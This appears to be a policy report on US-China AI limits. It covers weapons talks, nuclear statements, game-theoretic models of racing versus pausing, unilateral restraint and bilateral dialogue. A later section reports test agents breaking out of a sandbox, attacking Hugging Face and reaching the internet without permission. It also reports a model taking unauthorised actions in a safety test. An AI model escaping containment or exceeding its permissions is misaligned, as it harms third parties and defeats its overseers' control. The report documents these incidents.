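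None of these texts is a binding treaty. Countries could have started work on one in Geneva in November 2026, at a review of the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The conference ended on 21 November with only a promise to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

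Russia did most to bring this about. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russian delegates rejected the word "negotiate" and then a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, also holds the Americans responsible. But diplomats quoted by the *Guardian* said the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia stalled, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

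China, by contrast, was among the countries that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. That counts against the idea that Beijing always obstructs limits on AI. But China risked little by taking this position, because Russia was likely to block a treaty anyway. In October 2025 China had told the UN that it would back a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", and it still wanted countries to agree first on which weapons to cover. A treaty that used China's own definition of those weapons would prohibit very little.

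### The nuclear statement of 2024

Xi accepted a more specific limit when he met President Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments said in their accounts of the meeting that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022, and six months before the Lima meeting an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

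MIRI lists this as an agreement that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons, which is a little broader than what the leaders affirmed, since they spoke only about the decision to use the weapons. An army could keep that promise and still let AI study satellite images, judge whether an attack had begun and recommend a response. If the software wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president would still decide, but with bad information and only minutes to check it.

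Neither leader gave up much with this promise. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and no Chinese or American leader has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war. The promise could become harder to keep if China relies more on launching its missiles before enemy warheads land, as the Pentagon believes it plans to, because automation would then save time in responding to an attack.

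The UN went further in December 2025, when it voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over the whole system for commanding nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Russia were among the nine that voted against, but China was not. The United States was therefore willing to promise human control over the final decision, but not to accept a UN demand that covered everything leading up to it.

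### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Two years after Lima, the American side described a much wider understanding. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

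In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent's wording shifts. He began with "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The last version would even allow a general to order an invasion using drones that chose their own targets, because a person would have launched the operation.

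"Involved" is also a weak word. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*, the American military is reportedly aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer checking them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. A team of 20 splitting the work would have 72 seconds per target, which is hardly enough time to question the software's output.

Bessent's words are an American official's account of what Xi accepted. China takes a similar position, in principle, in its own published papers. Its 2022 paper calls for weapons that are "always under human control", and its ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that the world must ensure "autonomous machine killing does not occur". These statements are in one respect stronger than Bessent's, since human control means more than human involvement. But they came with China's narrow definition of a prohibited weapon,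 and they are not promises to the United States. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons either. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive covers the armed forces' own weapons, and a future defence secretary could rewrite it without asking Congress.

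The main US restraint on military AI is a review of autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most new kinds before the military starts formal development, and again before troops receive them. They look at whether the weapon will work as intended against a real enemy, whether operators can understand it, and whether its use would be lawful. Some defensive systems, such as guns that protect a ship from missiles, do not need this approval. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military has an urgent need.

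This is more concrete than anything China has published about its own procedures. China has a treaty duty to check that new weapons are lawful, but Mako finds that China discloses very little about how it does this. He adds that other major powers also disclose little about the weapons they are building. Outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA has strict internal rules.

The directive remained in force after the change of administration, but related policy became more permissive. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. He also ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. When OpenAI agreed new terms with the Pentagon that February, it cited the 2023 directive as one of the safeguards on autonomous weapons.

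### Can a company refuse?

Google showed in 2018 that an American company could turn the military down. The Pentagon had hired it for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, some resigned, and Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, and by May the Pentagon had raised the limit on one contract for Maven software, with the data company Palantir, to about $1.3 billion.

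Anthropic suffered greater consequences for its refusal. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. When Hegseth demanded permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its objection to surveillance was partly moral. Amodei said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

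Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to give in. When it did not, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

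China's counterpart is military-civil fusion, a policy of moving technology, money and skilled people between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. It works largely by making military business attractive, and CSET found that many of the PLA's newer suppliers advertise products with both civilian and military uses. The state can also compel companies. A 2010 defence mobilisation law lets it requisition civilian resources, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work.

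The United States can also compel companies. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make Anthropic comply. But Anthropic could publish its refusal, win public support and sue the government. A Chinese company would find it very hard to do any of these over a military contract. It might instead quietly avoid bidding or say that its product was unsuitable, so the lack of a well-known Chinese refusal does not prove that every company is willing.

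Some Chinese companies have publicly opposed military use of their products. The drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it did not want its products used in combat. Later that year Unitree, which makes four-legged robots, and five other robotics companies pledged not to arm their machines. In 2024 the PLA displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia. It looked like one of Unitree's, but the company said it did not sell to the Chinese military. Such companies also have a commercial reason to avoid military work, because links to the PLA can bring American sanctions.

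### Which limits cost anything?

China's proposed ban would require no sacrifice, because it covers a weapon that nobody wants. The nuclear statement restricts both countries very little for now. The understanding that Bessent described would also restrict them little if it applied only to launching major operations, since leaders want to make those decisions themselves. If it required a person to approve every target, it would slow both armies and make many drones useless under jamming, but neither government has said that it means this.

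The American directive constrains the military, because reviews take time and officials can reject a weapon. The waiver and the exemptions loosen that constraint. China's rule that people must be able to suspend any weapon could be more restrictive, but there is no public evidence that the PLA has given up a weapon to comply with it.

Companies have made the clearest sacrifices. Google gave up military work that later became very valuable, and Anthropic risked its contract and its place in the government market. In both cases the Pentagon found other suppliers, so the refusals restrained the companies much more than the military. Neither government is publicly known to have cancelled an AI weapon it wanted because of these limits.

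This makes a pause on frontier AI harder to agree on. The PLA is buying systems built on DeepSeek's models and the Pentagon is buying OpenAI's, so a halt to training better models would also limit what both militaries could use. Governments that have so far accepted only limits on their weapons that require little sacrifice would be making a military concession as well as an economic one.

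## Is it reasonable for one country to hold back alone?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him while arguing for talks with Beijing. Even if Bessent is right about China, its decision to race gives the United States a reason to race only if Americans would be better off with both countries racing than with China racing alone. That depends on what the winner gains, what the loser suffers and how much a second racer adds to the danger.

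### A two-country model

Suppose two equally capable countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The winner of a race gains w and the loser loses l. In a disaster, such as loss of control, both countries lose d. If both hold back, each gets c, the benefit of using and slowly improving the AI it already has. The chance of disaster is p with one racer and q with two. I assume q is higher than p because rivals have less time for testing and either can make the fatal mistake.

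| A country's payoff | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | c | −(1−p)l − pd |
| It races | (1−p)w − pd | (1−q)(w−l)/2 − qd |

A country that races alone wins unless disaster strikes, so it gains w with probability 1−p and loses d with probability p. If both countries race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to gain w or lose l, for an average of (w−l)/2.

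Start with a rival that holds back. Holding back too is at least as good as racing when c ≥ (1−p)w − pd. The right-hand side equals w − p(w+d), so the condition becomes:

p ≥ (w−c)/(w+d)

The numerator is what a country gains by winning instead of sharing restraint, and the denominator is how much better victory is than disaster. The loss from a rival's victory, l, does not appear in the fraction, so fear of Chinese dominance is no reason to race against a China that is holding back. It is still a reason to worry that China might not be holding back.

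Against a rival that races, l matters a lot. When w and l are equal, holding back is at least as good as racing if q ≥ p + (1−p)l/d. For holding back to make sense, joining the race must add enough danger to outweigh the near-certainty of losing by staying out.

Now let w and l be 10, c be 4 and d be 50. The first threshold is then 6/60, or 10%.

| | p = 5%, q = 10% | p = 15%, q = 20% | p = 15%, q = 40% |
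|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 7 for the racer, −12 for the other | 1 for the racer, −16 for the other | 1 for the racer, −16 for the other |
| Both race | −5 each | −10 each | −20 each |
| Best choice | Race, whatever the other does | Do what the other does | Hold back, whatever the other does |

When the risks are lowest, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 4 if the rival is cautious, and −5 instead of −12 if the rival races. But if both race, each gets −5 instead of the 4 it would get if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries can escape it only through an agreement that both can enforce.

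When p is 15% and q is 20%, each side prefers to match the other. Given the payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other side is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. In this case, Bessent's argument depends entirely on whether he is right about China.

When q rises to 40%, he is wrong even if China does race, because joining the race has a payoff of −20, which is worse than the average payoff of −16 from losing it.

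These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. If disaster were ten times as bad, a country should hold back when the other does at any risk above about 1.2%. If a government thought losing to China would be four times as bad as winning would be good, it would race even in the third case, because racing would score −29 and holding back −41.5. Many arguments about a pause are really about how bad disaster or losing to China would be.

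The model also leaves out a lot. In it, each country chooses once and cannot react to the other. Neither country is ahead, has the option of just slowing down, or learns anything by copying the other. Both governments also know the odds and agree on them, which is plainly false of the US and China.

### What other models of the race add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a more cautious team is less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the safety level that team chose. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much teams hate to lose. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a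 disaster. The payoffs in the two-country example correspond to an enmity of one-third.

If teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity, n is the number of teams, and µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two bitter enemies (e = 1) and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces that chance to zero without any change in the technology.

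Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two enemies know each other's capabilities, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts corners on safety. The modelled teams cannot stay out of the race, however, so the model is a better guide to how carefully countries race than to whether they should.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a bleaker model, in which a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down alone becomes less secure, so both sides cut safety to the minimum. But this follows almost directly from the definition of security, which leaves out the harm a disaster would do. The justification for leaving it out is that defeat by a rival seems immediate while loss of control seems distant. Some governments may think this way, but that does not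 show that they are right.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of disaster back into the model and finds conditions under which a pause serves a country's own interests. Two states choose between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their best choice depends mainly on the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the value of a safe victory. If the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all race and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that each should pause alongside a pausing rival once the ratio passes about 1.6, but should pause while its rival races only once the ratio passes about 8.9. With more uncertainty about whether anyone can win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

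A lead changes the result because the leader can have reason to pause when the follower does not, which should worry advocates of a pause. Suppose the leader would win an even race 88% of the time. It should pause alone once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, but the follower should join only once that ratio exceeds about 3.6. Between those ratios, the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it, as opponents of a Western pause predict.

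These thresholds warrant caution. In this model, a state that pauses still has about an 18% chance of winning against an equal that races, so the "pause" is closer to a careful slowdown than to a halt. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, but part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

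*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that react to each other over time as they choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Disaster becomes possible once the best model gets ahead of safety research, and a wider gap does not make it less likely. The paper compares racing with "pacing", in which the companies keep to the speed of safety research. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, and only pacing is stable if it is high. At levels of risk in between, either can last, and the result depends on what each company expects the other to do.

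Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, pacing requires the leader to accept an uncomfortable wait while the follower catches up. It also works only if the leader starts soon enough. Once models are far ahead of safety research, the leader loses so much by waiting that it prefers to keep racing.

A country that tries to go first and fails may not lose much, though. In one of their worked examples, a leader with a small advantage slows down, finds that its rival keeps racing, and then races too. It ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The figure is based on illustrative numbers, but it undermines the idea that any attempt to go first must be disastrous.

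Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues. They find that the longer a company can hide a new AI system, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing becomes to sustain. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can punish a rival that cheats, while the teams in the older paper choose only once. Governments can also respond to what they see, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them.

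### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that stops racing can still threaten one that continues. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) develops this idea under the name mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Because every government knows this, none should try to gain such an advantage. The paper argues that the major powers are already in this position.

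In the two-country model, with a 5% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 7 and mutual restraint is worth 4. If the other side threatens to wreck the project and leave the racer with nothing, restraint becomes the better choice once an attack has about a 43% chance of success.

I doubt that a government could rely on this threat. Unlike a missile test, which is visible from space, a better training method may exist only on a company's servers. AI also tends to improve in many small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threatened government might reasonably conclude that its rival was bluffing. A country that paused for long might also lose the AI-assisted hacking skills it needed for quieter kinds of sabotage, so the threat is most useful as insurance during a short pause.

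### Can the leader afford to slow?

A country that is ahead in AI can use its lead to work on safety. The American lead is probably several months. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to twelve months, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

That is less time than even moderate advocates of slowing down want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks the extra time is useful now because current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly, which they could not do in 2023. But if the United States slowed that much alone, it would lose its whole lead and perhaps more, so he seeks coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,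 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making AI safe will take many years, which makes the problem worse. Yet in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he wants the United States to go first by pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

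This plan makes the most sense in the middle case of the two-country model, where each side wants to match the other but doubts that the other will hold back. A visible and costly pause could remove some of that doubt. It could also tempt Beijing to drag out negotiations while its companies caught up. In the forum discussion that DMMF began, one person argued that countries are most dangerous when they see a brief chance to win, and an American pause might look like one.

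How much of the lead a slowdown uses up depends on which work stops. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while the rest of its research continues. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think this slightly understates the effect.

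A "waiting period" should do more. Under this rule, a company that has trained a stronger model must wait before using it to develop the next one, which slows recursive self-improvement directly. The same group estimates its effects as follows:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
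| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the longer rule has that effect only if it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, they suggest that the United States could hold back somewhat on its own without losing its lead. A lead of about seven months would narrowly survive the longer waiting period, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

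### Would the followers slow down too?

The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depended on American progress. It does partly depend on it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This takes far fewer resources than learning to produce good answers by trial and error, especially for long tasks such as writing and testing software.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, White House officials made similar accusations against Chinese companies, and in September the administration issued a security warning about distillation, according to the Center for American Progress. The accusers are a competitor and a rival government, so they have reasons to exaggerate.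 But the Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed support the accusations, as does the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which sources partly blamed on American defences.

Followers can also learn from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well and came with a paper explaining how DeepSeek had trained it. DeepSeek knew that the general approach was worth pursuing, even though it could not have copied the hidden reasoning.

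An American pause would probably slow Chinese developers, but not immediately, because they could still copy models already on sale. If Chinese companies were eight months behind, and advanced at full speed when they could copy but at half speed when they could not, they would draw level eight months into the pause and only then slow down. After 16 months they would be four months ahead instead of eight. A follower's reliance on copying therefore limits how far it can pull ahead, but does little to protect the Americans' initial lead.

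To protect that lead, American companies would also have to make their best existing models harder to copy. They would have to keep unreleased models off the market and lose sales, since each new release gives followers something better to learn from. Pausing training but releasing models as usual might be the worst arrangement for the United States, because it would stop the leader while still helping the followers.

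The half-speed figure is invented, and the real one could be higher. DeepSeek and Zhipu have strong researchers who are already working on continual learning and self-training. A commenter on DMMF's post asked how long the West would have to stop before China built AGI by itself, and suggested that a year was very likely too short and a century probably long enough. The follower effect is a fairly good argument for a pause of some months but a poor one for a pause of ten years.

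Copying could also spread caution. The Center for American Progress wants American companies to publish their research on alignment and control even if China does not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use it in models that people download all over the world. The method that taught early chatbots to follow instructions began partly as safety research and turned out to be very profitable, so the Center is too optimistic when it argues that such research gives nobody a lasting competitive advantage. But Americans have more to lose from an uncontrollable Chinese model than from a slightly more useful one, so publishing most of this work seems sensible.

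### When the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree to do the same. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Nixon said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

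His advisers also had practical reasons. Germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed germ weapons to deter an attack. Officials also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This is an early version of the argument about followers, because the leader's own research was creating the danger.

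The decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

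Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Americans were in fact holding back, which might have influenced the Soviet scientists if they had believed it.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this history. The United States held back alone, kept its promise for decades and suffered no obvious military harm, although its main rival cheated on a huge scale. But its example did not persuade that rival, and a treaty without verification made the cheating easier to hide. The closest parallel with AI is the failure to make restraint believable. It is less clear that going first would be as safe with AI, because Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought nearly useless, while American and Chinese leaders both expect AI to make their countries richer and stronger.

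### Companies that stopped training

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thousands of agents had broken out of a closed test environment, and hundreds had taken part in the attack. In late July, OpenAI paused training for two weeks while it improved its security (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

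The pause was limited to reinforcement learning for OpenAI's latest deployment models, while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. But some of the restraint lasted longer than two weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that some of OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold.

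The repairs did not fix the problem. On 20 September another agent, which should have had no internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and again paused training of its most advanced ones.

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. That left fewer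 engineers to work on products while the company was competing for customers.

All of these pauses followed accidents, and fear of more accidents is the most likely motive. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had a commercial reason to look careful. But no incident prompted the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft before it trained the next model, so it postponed the training from November until at least January.

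None of this gave China the lead. Kimi K3 fell in the rankings while the American companies were pausing some of their training. This is only weak evidence about the effect of pausing, because the pauses were short and partial, and new models depend on training done months earlier. But it does show that a leading company can stop important work for a few weeks and keep its lead.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that pauses like these are a good first step but that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify. The two-country model supports his view, because a pause announced after it has ended, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's both were in August, cannot reassure a rival in time for the rival to match it.

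The American government has also held its companies back without waiting for China. According to the Center for American Progress, it used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The think tank describes this as effectively a secret licensing system and says it exempts Chinese open-weight models. If that is accurate, American developers faced tighter limits in the United States than their Chinese competitors did. Bessent's government was already restricting releases unilaterally when he said that one-sided restraint on development was impossible.

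### A ban in American law

The most ambitious proposal for the United States to act alone is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The magazine objects that the ban would cover systems that already exist.

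A law has two advantages over a company's promise. It binds every developer in the country, so careful companies do not lose customers to reckless domestic rivals. It is also harder to reverse, which should make it more convincing to the Chinese government. But the difficulty of reversing it is also a danger, because American law cannot stop Chinese laboratories. If China kept advancing, Congress would have to change the law before American companies could respond.

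In November Casar named a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Companies could still sell and improve most products, so they would give up less. The ban would also target the work that makes a small lead most valuable and most dangerous. But self-improvement happens inside companies, where a foreign government can hardly see it, and Zhipu has already set aside money for it. Chinese leaders would therefore have little reason to believe that American companies were obeying the ban, or Americans to trust China if it promised to do the same.

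Either bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and his treasury secretary has already ruled out a pause. A more defensible law for a country acting alone would slow frontier AI development for a fixed number of months, make the best American models harder to copy, and lapse unless China did something comparable. If China refused, the United States would probably still be ahead, or close to it, but it would have gained only a few months for safety research, far less than Sanders or Lifland thinks the world needs.

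## Have China and the United States agreed on any limits?

The only limit on AI that China and the United States have both put on record is that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By early December 2026, the two governments had also agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither had promised to delay a model, cap the size of a training run or admit foreign inspectors.

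### Five meetings in three years

| Meeting | What both governments recorded | What only one side said |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and countries should cooperate on the risks | Nothing of importance |
| Geneva, May 2024 | They had exchanged views | Washington raised China's misuse of AI; Beijing objected to American restrictions |
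| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI would follow | Bessent: the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, another exchange by the end of November, and a channel for incidents | The White House: both sides would call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders had discussed AI | Bessent: people should be involved in military decisions made by AI |

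The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British summit, had the support of 28 countries and the EU. It described the danger in strong language but committed nobody to restraint. On the summit's second day, the United States and several allies backed government testing of new models before release, but China did not join them.

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI later that month, and their officials met once, in Geneva. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Americans came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the make-up of the delegations and want future ones to pair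 senior officials with technical experts. In August 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi met the American national security adviser, and China's account of the meeting indicated that a second round would follow (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024). It did not take place before Biden left office, and the talks lapsed.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman announced that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. But Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) reports that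 Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks.

The talks started about four months later. On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

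### What the Washington summit settled

Xi's state visit to Washington later in September produced the firmest agreement so far, because each government published its own text and the two nearly match. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had adopted Trump's term, "super intelligence", but China's text does not support that claim.

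The incident channel could be useful even though it sets no limits. Before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July show how this could happen. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the American government was behind it, and a prompt call from Washington could have helped.

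But neither government has explained which incidents would require a call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A company might also hide an accident from its own government, which then could not warn anyone.

Some people compared the channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That hotline did not limit any weapons either. The two governments signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of agreeing to set up the hotline in 1963, but they had already been negotiating the ban for years. China and the United States have not publicly begun negotiating a limit on AI development.

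### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public confirmation that the dialogue met. On 8 October a reporter asked when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the foreign ministry's spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). On 10 November Bessent still spoke of the dialogue's work as something to come. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks were still expected a week later.

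Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor a limit on AI. Officials may have met without announcing it, especially since the trade teams were already in contact. But by early December neither government appeared to have reported a November session or any result from one.

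Reports of Trump's position in Shenzhen conflict. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that he warned against regulation because it could hamper innovation. The same day, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Trump could oppose global rules and still accept a few guardrails with China alone. But BigGo is a news aggregator, it did not describe the guardrails, and the Chinese account contains no such agreement. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Until one of the governments publishes a text, "minimum guardrails" is therefore best read as a description of the meeting's mood.

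### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

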